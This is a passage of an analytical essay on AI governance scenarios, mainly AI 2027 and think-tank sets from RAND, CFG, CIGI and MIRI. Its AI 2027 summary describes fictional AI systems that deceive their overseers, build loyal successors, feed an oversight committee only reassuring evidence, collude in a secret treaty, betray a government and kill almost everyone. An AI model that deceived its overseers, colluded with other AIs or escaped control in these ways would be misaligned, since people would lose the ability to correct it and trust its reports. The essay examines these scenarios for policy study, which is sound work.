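The World Economic Forum does better with Tech-based Survival, a scenario that includes both competing regulations and technology controls. The advice to invest in modular supply chains and compliance with several blocs' rules suits the scanner company, and the scenario describes the company's present position quite well.

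It is less useful once one of the two conditions changes. If the rival governments reach a deal and lift the chip restrictions, the nearest scenario is Digitalized Order, where the World Economic Forum lists global interoperability of regulations and standards as one of the main opportunities. A company that followed this scenario would cancel the second scanner and cut its compliance staff. Cancelling the scanner would make sense, but the company would still need the staff, because a deal over chips doesn't repeal the first market's safety law.

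The opposite change is just as hard to plan for. If the first market relaxed its law while the export controls stayed, the company could save a large part of its compliance budget. It would still be in the same scenario, Tech-based Survival, because regulation there is already lax in places and divided between blocs.

The company can fix this without a bigger scenario set. Within Tech-based Survival, it can ask whether the safety law and the export controls will each stay in force, and plan for all four combinations of answers. It needs these plans only for products that face both restrictions. A business that sells in one country and buys its AI from a large supplier can skip this exercise, since a scenario that describes the general climate is probably enough.

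It is uncertain how many companies resemble the scanner maker. Few respondents to The Information's reader survey saw regulation as a main driver of AI, but 51% expected regional differences in regulation to increase the need for separate AI strategies in different markets. Nearly half of all respondents worked for companies with revenues below $10 million, which are less likely to sell under several legal systems. The share could well be higher among the multinationals that the World Economic Forum asked its strategy officers about.

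## AI 2027 and its single decision point

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story, with dates, in which AI comes to outperform people at every kind of task. It begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. The five authors used no scenario axes. They wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again many times. They finished the worse ending first and later added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

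The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It barely qualifies as a scenario set, because the group calls it a forecast. It is still worth coding because its two endings share one past and split at one vote, so it is unusually easy to see which political variable changes.

### Why the authors wrote one story

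The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains why the scenario is so detailed. Claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, while concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. Writing out the whole sequence also made the authors notice questions and connections they had missed. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

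One of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions shows the benefit of being specific. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario in which the United States restricted chip exports to China in mid-2024. The actual restrictions came in late 2022, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo was right about the policy but wrong about the date, and anyone can check both. A quadrant with a label like "fragmented world" would be much harder to grade.

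A story can also show how one variable changes another. In AI 2027, the American government tightens its control over the leading AI company because China has stolen from the company. A matrix can put strong state control and intense rivalry in the same quadrant, but it doesn't explain why one would lead to the other.

However, every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, another co-author, accepts this trade-off in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thinks it is valuable to work through a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely.

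A single story is also hard to adjust. A policy team that wants to know what would happen if Congress passed an AI law in 2026 has to write its own branch. AI 2027 encourages this, and its authors planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

### How the state takes hold of the leading company

AI 2027 calls the leading American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, both invented to avoid singling out real companies. The American government gains control of OpenBrain mainly through a contract that the Department of Defense signs in late 2026, and legislation plays almost no part. AI 2027 says in a note that the executive branch is basically the only body that can stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too poorly informed.

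Competition with China drives most of the later events. By mid-2026, export controls and a lack of government support have left China with about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its leader responds by starting to nationalise Chinese AI research. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows the US government Agent-2, a system that can hack nearly as well as the best humans. The President decides not to nationalise the company but adds security requirements to its contract. Before they take effect, China steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

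The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The United States and China both move forces around Taiwan. In May, the contract requires a security clearance for anyone working on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. By August, the government is wiretapping employees and has tightened chip export controls. It also has contingency plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and to attack data centres in China.

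These measures are hard to classify as regulation or rivalry. They bind an AI developer, as regulation does, but their purpose is to keep secrets from China, and none of them requires OpenBrain to show that its systems are safe. They fit better under rivalry, although a careful reader could disagree.

AI 2027 presents two alternatives before the crisis. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but the President already supports OpenBrain. In August, American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like, but officials prefer to widen the American lead, and China approaches them without success.

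In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Agent-4 already does most of the company's research. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

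The White House expands its contract again to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

### Two endings with two different agreements

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. The committee stays in place but does little to restrain the company, because Agent-5 gives it only reassuring evidence. OpenBrain's American competitors play no further part in this ending.

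In November 2027, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public supports talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees. Both countries then build large arsenals of AI-designed weapons.

The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that ends the arms build-up. It also replaces both countries' AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. Neither government knows that the two misaligned AI systems have negotiated a compromise between themselves. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030.

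In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so the outcome depends on two members' votes. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and shuts down Agent-4 once they prove that it lied. The company then builds a less capable system whose reasoning people can read.

OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To regain it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down five American competitors' advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The competitors' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. The Oversight Committee grows to 5–10 executives and 5–10 officials, including the President, and must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals.

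Oversight at home doesn't make the United States more willing to deal with China. In December 2027, diplomats debate doing nothing, going to war, pausing development, merging the two countries' research and creating an international regulator. They reach no agreement, because neither government wants to be seen to give in and neither trusts the other to comply. The US tightens export controls again. In February 2028, the President chooses a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose", while American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40%.

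In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in July 2028. By then the American AI is aligned but the Chinese one is not, and the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government. The two systems divide up the resources of outer space and draft a decoy treaty for the public. The White House knows about the real bargain, but Beijing doesn't. Both countries start replacing their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI.

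The treaty averts a war. Around 2030, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup after its AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests. Other countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

### What changes at the vote

The table codes the three variables for the United States. China's government controls its developers from 2026 in both endings. The letters refer to the eight combinations of regulation, coordination and rivalry.

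| Period | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the vote | Weak | Weak | Intense | H |
| Race, before the 2029 agreement | Weak | Weak | Intense | H |
| Race, after it | Weak | Strong on paper | Mild on paper | E on paper |
| Slowdown, before the July 2028 agreement | Strong for the leading developer | Weak | Intense | D |
| Slowdown, after it | Strong for the leading developer | Strong | Mild in public | A or B |

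The two endings of AI 2027 share one history until the committee votes, so the level of rivalry is the same in both at that point. Over the two years before the vote, rivalry escalates from export controls to theft, sabotage and military moves. More importantly, it stays intense in both endings for at least nine months after the vote. During those months, the endings differ in regulation but not in international coordination or great-power rivalry.

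The branch therefore depends on domestic oversight, though in a narrow sense. The committee has the same members and powers in both endings when it votes. The government has the authority to stop Agent-4 either way, and the endings differ in whether the committee uses it. The stronger controls, including the forced merger and the approval of changes to the AI's goals, come only after the committee uses that authority.

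Even in the slowdown ending, regulation is strong only in some respects. The oversight committee includes the executives it oversees. Congress passes payments for displaced workers but no law that limits AI, and new economic zones exempt robot factories from the usual red tape. In its summary of this ending, the AI Futures Project describes a superintelligence aligned to senior OpenBrain and government officials, which gives them power over humanity's fate. AI 2027 leaves open whether those officials ever hand that power back to democratic institutions.

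The coding rule separates regulation from the other two variables, but coordination and rivalry are harder to tell apart. In both endings, the two countries race until they sign an agreement, then publicly stop. The exception comes after the slowdown treaty, when the American AI secretly helps bring down the Chinese government. Anyone who counts that as rivalry would code the period as B, where rivals keep an agreement and continue to compete.

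A single scale from conflict to cooperation, like GO-Science's, would not capture the main difference between the endings, because both begin in conflict and later produce a treaty that looks cooperative. One treaty conceals a deal between two misaligned AIs, and the other conceals an American victory. The name "slowdown" is also misleading, since OpenBrain slows down for only a few months and the United States never stops racing.

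The two endings differ in whether alignment succeeds as well as in how the committee votes, so they don't show that oversight alone makes the difference between survival and extinction. In the slowdown ending, researchers find a training method that produces an aligned system by January 2028, about three months after they start looking. If they had failed, the same committee with the same powers could have presided over a disaster. The race ending could have turned out well if Agent-4 had been aligned from the start. AI 2027 reports that most people its writers have spoken to at leading AI companies expect something like that.

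### What two endings leave out

C, F and G never occur in AI 2027. In C and G, the great powers aren't racing, but the story assumes that they are from 2026 on. In F, rivals keep an agreement while leaving their own developers largely unregulated.

The largest gap in AI 2027 is the absence of binding legislation before the crisis. The safety researchers have to persuade a committee to stop using a system that is already running most of the company, and their evidence is circumstantial. A law passed in 2026 might have required OpenBrain to show that Agent-4 was safe before using it internally, which would have put the burden of proof on the company. Such a law could have failed, or OpenBrain could have found a way around it, but neither ending helps a government decide whether to pass one.

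AI 2027 also leaves out an early US–China agreement, though it contains most of the material needed to write one. By August 2027, China wants a treaty. An appendix describes how each side could check the other's compliance, for example by sending inspectors to confirm that chips are switched off or by fitting chips with monitoring hardware. Some cheating would be tolerable, because a small hidden data centre couldn't keep up with the large monitored ones. AI 2027 presents the obstacle as mainly political. A third ending in which the President accepts China's offer would need few new assumptions about technology.

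Other states have almost no influence. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the company counts only public release as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about OpenBrain's internal systems. The European summits change nothing. In August 2027, Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, but Taiwan appears only as a place that China might invade. AI 2027 doesn't consider whether Taiwan's government might use chips as leverage, though it would probably be reluctant to do so against its main protector.

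AI 2027's two endings also don't show strong oversight of several independent companies. In the slowdown ending, oversight comes from merging the competitors into one project, so the ending doesn't show whether a regulator could supervise five separate companies.

### Criticism and the authors' answers

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticises the slowdown ending as too hopeful. It calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". An appendix to AI 2027 had already conceded part of this. It describes the slowdown ending as muddling through with luck, intense technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and admits that its assumptions about alignment are optimistic. The disagreement is over how optimistic those assumptions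 are. If MIRI is right, only the race ending is a serious forecast, and the vote that separates it from the slowdown ending matters less than it appears to.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) sums up the choice as total annihilation or a utopia "from the US perspective". That qualification is fair, because in the hopeful ending American AI systems cheat China in a treaty and help to overthrow its government. In an appendix, *AI 2027*'s authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they think voting to slow down is better than voting to race. This answers the charge that they are recommending American dominance, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't find a plausible good ending that a Chinese reader would also accept.

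Other critics doubt that governments could hand over power so quickly. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told eWeek in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have evolved over decades. *AI 2027* partly supports this view, since slow procurement delays the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's systems in 2026. But a year later, senior officials and military leaders come to depend on Agent-5 within months. According to the scenario, this happens because Agent-5 gives better advice than anyone else and those who refuse it lose out to rivals who use it. This explanation seems more plausible for a senator's office than for a missile command.

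A general critique of the AI race in Lawfare argues that it has no finish line and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because AI knowledge leaks. AI 2027 is partly consistent with this, since China gains a great deal by stealing Agent-2. But in the scenario the US catches the last Chinese spy in August 2027, and from then on a lead is worth having. If secrets kept leaking, the argument that wins the vote in the race ending would be weaker, because a short pause would sacrifice less and a lead would be harder to keep.

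Some readers complain that people take the scenario as a warning about losing to China, whatever its authors intended. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade. How policymakers read it affects how much weight they should give its account of rivalry. They can check the rivalry against events if they treat it as a prediction, but if they treat it as the premise of a cautionary tale, they may accept it without asking whether governments could change it.

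### What the grading covers

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and finds most of the qualitative predictions on track. It does not assess government or geopolitics. It quotes the scenario's line about a race against China and American competitors, but comments only on how much AI helps with research.

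The grading of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 neither supports nor undermines its assumptions about governance, because very little happens in the story's politics that year. The first major tests of those assumptions are China's nationalisation of AI research in mid-2026 and the American defence contract in late 2026.

AI 2027 places OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but its authors now estimate that the leading American company is ahead by two months at most. If a committee slowed one company, another American company would therefore quickly take the lead. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict all of them at about the same time, by merging them or passing a law that covered the whole industry.

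The slower pace could also change who makes the decision. With an adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff, the grading moves the story's 2027 events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The vote would then fall around early 2030, under a President who took office in January 2029. The project has since updated its forecasts, so these dates aren't its latest.

### A later scenario built on an agreement

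In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario with very different politics, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike GO-Science's scenarios, which are policy-off, Plan A is built around a policy.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin of the plan. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal, under which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors want a deal between all major powers, under which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and under verification. AI companies would have to be open about everything except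 their model weights.

Plan A includes much of what AI 2027 leaves out, above all an early agreement and a role for other countries. But its domestic rules for developers are the ones the United States and China have agreed on, so Plan A alone can't show what domestic regulation would achieve if China refused. Whether it belongs in A or B depends on how much the two countries still compete under the agreement.

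The plan may be refused, and Washington may not be interested in it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Semafor reports criticism of the plan from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

Less than a month after Plan A, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which makes tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation. The United States could presumably adopt domestic rules without waiting for a treaty, which would combine strong regulation with weak coordination. In AI 2027, that combination arises only after a leak, a public backlash and a 6–4 vote.

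## Governance variables in think-tank scenarios

Think tanks write AI scenarios mainly for officials, who can pass laws, negotiate treaties and restrict exports. Think tanks therefore have more reason than consultancies to show what happens when one of these policies changes and the others don't.

Four recent sets of scenarios differ widely in how far they treat governance as a variable. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios that policymakers can use to test their plans. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes eight ways artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change the balance of power. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, presents five scenarios from a workshop held by the Centre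 for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher write for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not for MIRI as a whole.

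| Set | Purpose | Stated variables | Combinations | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Let policymakers test policies against varied futures | Nine yes-or-no parameters, shown to readers as two: pace of progress and centralisation | 512 | 5, each with two endings |
| Pavel and colleagues | Prepare American policymakers for AGI's largest effects on world order | Centralisation of AGI development, and who gains power from it | 8 | 8 |
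| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Bring out neglected risks to national and global security | AI capability, controllability and number of leading developers | 30 | 5 |
| Barnett and Scher | Organise about 400 research questions | None; each scenario rests on a governance strategy | None | 4 |

### How the teams chose their variables

CFG kept a parameter only if changing it could alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement, and if it was as causally independent of the other parameters as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash matters mainly by making an AI agreement or an end to ever-larger training runs more likely, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become.

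The independence test helps explain why the US–China race and a multilateral agreement have separate parameters, since CFG evidently regarded neither as a by-product of the other. Domestic regulation is neither a parameter nor on the published list of rejected ones. The closest item on that list is the 2024 US presidential election, which CFG rejected because it would matter mainly by affecting other things, such as export controls and the chance of a race with China.

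CFG then discarded combinations by looking at two or three parameters at a time, which also shaped the politics of the scenarios. One rule assumed that, without a multilateral agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of China's. That makes sense if the front-runner is American. But if it is Chinese, both can be true, because the Americans have no lead. Read literally, the rule excludes a Chinese developer with a year's lead in a world without an agreement, a future that American and European officials would probably want to examine.

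Governance was the main question in RAND's early scenarios and became part of the narrative in the final ones. The interview guide in Pavel and colleagues grouped the early versions by whether governance "wins" or "loses". Governance won if AGI development continued under control or stopped, and lost if power passed to AI systems, to one country or alliance, or to nonstate actors.

Pavel and colleagues conducted 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. Interviewees regularly described the centralisation of AGI development as critical to the outcome, so the team made it the first axis. American policy can also influence centralisation, for instance through chip export controls, which made the axis more useful to the intended readers. The second axis is the outcome: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or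 never arrives because development halts. The team acknowledges that the two axes are "not fully independent". They chose scenarios for their potential impact, even when they thought them unlikely.

The Canadian workshop took place in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, with about 30 participants from government, research and industry. In the published report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish five rates of AI progress (from a stall to superintelligence), two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They picked five that raise new or neglected security problems, and favoured the extreme ones because governments are least prepared for them. They left out the level at which AI matches people because they expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately.

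The paper includes a scenario in which people can control superintelligence, although it considers this highly unlikely, at least in the near term. The paper's reason is that some companies and policymakers are aiming for this outcome, so somebody should examine what would happen if they succeeded.

### Counting the leading developers

Three of the four sets emphasize how many developers lead in AI. The teams overlap, so their agreement about what matters most is not fully independent. CFG consulted 20 outside experts, including Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their report. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind AI 2027, were also among the 20. Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD's capability scenarios, contributed individually.

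RAND's centralisation axis mixes state control with market concentration. Pavel and colleagues put both The New '90s, which is mainly about state control, and The AGI Coup, which is mainly about market concentration, in the row where one actor leads. In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the US government, which decides to control its development directly. In The AGI Coup, a few rich companies dominate the market, deploy AGI hastily and lose control of it.

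The axis from centralised to decentralised control doesn't distinguish company control from state control, which is a problem for an official who thinks a few companies have too much power over AI. Breaking up the companies would move the country towards the decentralised end, but nationalising them would leave it at the centralised end.

All three governance variables can also affect where a scenario falls on the axis. According to Pavel and colleagues, AI development could become more centralised because of export controls on advanced chips, rules about who may develop AI, or formal coalitions between countries. The export controls are a sign of rivalry, the rules are regulation, and the coalitions are coordination. All three move a scenario in the same direction, so readers can tell which one was responsible only from the story.

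CFG avoids part of this problem by distinguishing a dominant company from a dominant country. One parameter records whether any single developer is at least a year ahead, and another records whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Neither records whether a government controls the leading developer.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota allow the leader in AI to be either a company or a state, and suggest that the distinction might fade. A company with extremely powerful AI could influence its government, and a government with the same technology could take a larger role in the economy. They still expect companies and states to have different aims. They think a state or international organisation with adequate checks on its power would be more likely than a company to use AI for the general good.

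Their variable for the number of developers produces the most closely matched pair of scenarios in any of the four sets. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both assume a superintelligence that its operators can control. In Hypercompetition, two or more actors have one and the main danger is war between them, while in Hyperpower only one actor does and the main danger is global tyranny. An official who wants to end an AI race by winning it can see from this pair that winning also carries a catastrophic risk.

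The pair doesn't isolate great-power rivalry, though, because the count includes companies as well as states. Two American companies with superintelligence would qualify as Hypercompetition even if the US and China weren't competing. The remedies would also differ, because the US government could force two American companies to merge but would need a treaty or a threat to restrain a Chinese one.

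### Where governance sits in each set

As before, the labels in the next table are an outside reading.

| Set | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Narrative detail | Its own parameter | Its own parameter |
| Pavel and colleagues | Narrative detail | Narrative detail | Assumed by the outcome axis, with its intensity a narrative detail |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Mostly left for the policy response | Mostly left for the policy response | Narrative detail |
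| Barnett and Scher | Differs between scenarios | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination |

CFG's row in the table depends on how it defines its nine parameters. None of them covers domestic regulation, so they leave out a policy choice that matters in one of CFG's stories. In Decentralised Mayhem, an ending of the Plateau scenario, an American company releases a powerful open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Civil society groups call for regulation, but governments hold back, especially in Europe, where open models help public services protect sensitive data. In December 2027 a research collective breaks the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

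In this scenario, the United States, the EU and China have hastily passed harmonised laws by mid-2028 against openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Relations between the major powers are worsening, and the latest AI summit attracts mostly Western countries. The rivals therefore adopt similar strict rules on open models without much diplomacy, which is close to row D of the eight combinations.

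Plateau includes governments' decision not to regulate, but its two endings split earlier, depending on whether an enormous training run succeeds. Readers can therefore compare a world with better AI and a wave of hacking to one with weaker AI and less trouble, but the scenario doesn't show how an early ban on open models would differ from a late one.

Pavel and colleagues at RAND consider "related variables", including the relationship between government and industry and states' appetite for global governance, only where they are particularly important to a scenario. Their conclusion lists US–China competition, public–private relationships and the capacity for AI governance as separate influences on the outcome. They thus distinguish these factors when explaining the scenarios, though they didn't use them to build the set of scenarios.

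RAND's outcome axis measures the gains of the United States against those of its adversaries, so every scenario includes some rivalry by assumption, but its intensity varies. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling permanently behind and might threaten military action against Taiwan. In The New '90s, the American lead is too large for anyone to challenge.

RAND's scenarios differ in which states coordinate. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, American and European regulators agree on a common approach to AGI and deny the technology to geopolitical adversaries, so closer coordination among allies means more rivalry. In The Corked Bottle, the rivals themselves sign a treaty. Both scenarios would score high on a variable that measured only whether states agree on common rules. CFG's agreement parameter avoids this by requiring the United States, the EU and China all to take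 part.

In the Canadian set, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list political context, geopolitical context and global conflict among the "Other Variables" that they say they have mostly left out or implicitly assumed. They treat governance instead as a response to the scenarios, recommending wider adoption of AI and stronger cyber defences in AI Stall, coordinated regulation in Precarious Precipice, and international cooperation in the three superintelligence scenarios.

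This resembles GO-Science's policy-off rule, but applied to every government. It suits a workshop meant to find risks, because officials can look at a danger before anyone has dealt with it. It is less useful for judging whether the remedy is available, because international cooperation is easy to recommend when a scenario doesn't specify how hostile the United States and China are.

### Strategies presented as scenarios

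Barnett and Scher based their scenarios partly on strategies that other people had proposed, rather than on crossed variables, and used them to group their research questions. In Light-Touch, governments continue to intervene little in private AI development. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and to control AI worldwide. This scenario draws on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Threat of Sabotage resembles a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

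Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt, in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development (the off switch) and later use them to impose a worldwide moratorium. Building the switch doesn't commit anyone to the moratorium, so they hope that governments less worried about extinction will support the switch too.

In the table, the four risk ratings are Barnett and Scher's own, but the codes for regulation, coordination and rivalry are not.

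| Scenario | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Strong | Strong | Mild | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | Strong, through state control | Weak | Intense | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Weak | Weak | Intense | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Unspecified | Weak | Intense | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

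These scenarios are mainly policy regimes. Barnett and Scher refer to "the governance strategy that underlies each scenario" and ask what would make it viable and how it could end well. But a regime that one government can choose may be an external condition for another. The US National Project, for example, is an option for the American government but a circumstance the Canadian government can't choose. No single government can choose Threat of Sabotage, because it requires at least two that can credibly threaten each other.

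Unlike a policy-off set, a set like this builds the policy into each scenario, so an American official can't test a national AI project against the US National Project scenario. They can ask how to get from one regime to another, which is the subject of many of the research questions. Barnett and Scher draw a tree of possible moves between the regimes, so governance can change within one future. Light-Touch might lead to a national project, for example, and the project might later give way to a halt.

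The table also roughly compares light and heavy state control when coordination is weak. The risk of misuse falls from high under Light-Touch to low under the US National Project, because a central project can enforce safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous systems. The risk of losing control stays high, since state ownership does not by itself make an AI system's goals safe. The risks of war and harmful lock-in, such as a permanent global dictatorship, both rise.

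Regulation alone does not explain these changes, because the US National Project also seeks dominance over other countries. Barnett and Scher list "less international provocation" as an advantage of Light-Touch. The higher risk of war may come mostly from the pursuit of dominance. A government could supervise its AI companies closely for safety without that aim, but none of the four scenarios shows this.

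The favourable ratings for a halt follow mainly from the scenario's description, so they probably apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing one as a disadvantage but don't include it in the risk columns. A government choosing a strategy would also want to know what happens if negotiations fail halfway.

Coordination and rivalry are merged because every scenario with weak coordination has intense rivalry, and the only one with strong coordination has mild rivalry. Threat of Sabotage is the closest to an exception. It is stable only if each country can see the other's AI projects and disrupt them before they give a decisive advantage. The projects must therefore be secure against terrorists while remaining visible to rival governments. Barnett and Scher think maintaining this balance may require so much multilateral coordination that the result would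 eventually look like an off switch. Rivals would then be cooperating on inspection while still threatening each other, which warrants a separate scenario.

### Two rivals, with and without a treaty

RAND's Cold War 2 and The Corked Bottle come closest to varying coordination while holding rivalry constant. In both, the United States and China distrust each other and want AGI's military and economic benefits, and AGI remains so expensive or difficult to build that only a few actors can attempt it.

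In Cold War 2, the two countries have no agreement. Each develops AGI as fast as it can, tries to deny the other chips and research, and encourages other nations to depend on its systems. They end up with AGI of roughly equal strength. Autonomous ships, aircraft and cyber weapons make an accidental war more likely, particularly in the disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

In The Corked Bottle, a scenario by Pavel and colleagues, a serious AI malfunction, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into signing a treaty that obliges them to restrict AGI development and admit international monitors to their data centres. The United States and China both sign, then skirt the treaty's requirements and continue to fund powerful AGI development, although the treaty slows them considerably. A July 2025 RAND newsletter summarised the scenario more simply, as one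 in which the world halts AGI development by multiple actors.

Rivalry is therefore intense in both scenarios. Coordination rises only partly in The Corked Bottle, because neither country fully complies with the treaty.

The most useful lesson for policymakers is that rivals may not need to trust each other to sign a treaty, since a shared scare could be enough. Even with cheating on both sides, the scenario's treaty slows development and keeps AGI away from terrorists and other nonstate actors. But both countries still need intelligence work and military planning, because either might abandon the treaty and openly pursue AGI for military dominance.

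Inspection matters more than goodwill in this pair. Monitoring is patchy in The Corked Bottle, so each government looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as sudden scientific breakthroughs or an unexpected change in economic growth. Those signs might appear too late to be much use. A government that expected this future would benefit from developing ways to check data centres before any accident happens, because negotiators who start afterwards will have to rely on whatever tools already exist.

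For a world like Cold War 2, Pavel and colleagues also suggest unofficial expert talks about AGI, a modest step that could identify a few areas for cooperation. Such talks have eased tensions between rivals in the past. If the AGI talks covered inspection methods, they would prepare for a treaty, and they could go ahead without one.

The comparison between Cold War 2 and The Corked Bottle is limited because the scenarios differ in more than the treaty. The accident changes how dangerous both governments think AGI is, so it might have made them more careful even without a treaty. AGI also exists in Cold War 2 but not, at least officially, in The Corked Bottle. The treaty itself makes each country restrict its own developers, so regulation increases along with coordination. Comparing the scenarios therefore separates coordination from rivalry, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement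 each government could have achieved through its own laws.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota instead sketch a comparison that keeps the technology constant. In Precarious Precipice, the AI systems of 2030 outperform people at many computer tasks, but technical bottlenecks keep them short of AGI. A footnote imagines a coordinated global ban causing the same plateau, so this comparison also increases regulation and coordination together. They think such a ban would be hard to maintain but could leave the world very prosperous and significantly less precarious, probably because a technical bottleneck might give way at any time, whereas a successful ban would stop people from trying to remove it.

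A third comparison is between CFG's Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios. Both follow the same path in automating AI research until 2027, and in both the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 3.25-fold a year. A major AI incident then slows progress in Diplomacy, while a state-backed training run produces a leap in Arms Race. The shock, the politics and the pace of progress all change at about the same time, so comparing the scenarios can't separate their effects.

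Growth in training runs also slows in Hot War, an ending of Arms Race, because an invasion of Taiwan disrupts supply chains. Slower growth could therefore accompany either greater caution or the outbreak of war, and officials who monitor AI through computing power alone could not tell which.

### The case for separate variables

CFG makes the fullest case for using many variables. It chose morphological analysis because the method can handle more dimensions than a two-axis matrix, and it cites Norway's use of the method in security planning. GO-Science's 2024 edition used the same approach and appeared while CFG was still working, which made the team more confident in its choice. Research on how the risks of advanced AI differ is older than any of these four sets. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) already cited Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's *Examining the differential risk from high-level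 artificial intelligence and the question of control*.

CFG's strongest argument is that each independent parameter adds something to the scenarios that the others can't, and its reasons for including the two governance parameters support this. A US–China race could lead to war and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Without a multilateral agreement, a single actor may push ahead regardless of the danger to everyone else. These problems call for different measures. A crisis hotline might prevent a war without limiting AI, and a binding limit on AI would be needed even if the most reckless developer came from a country outside the race.

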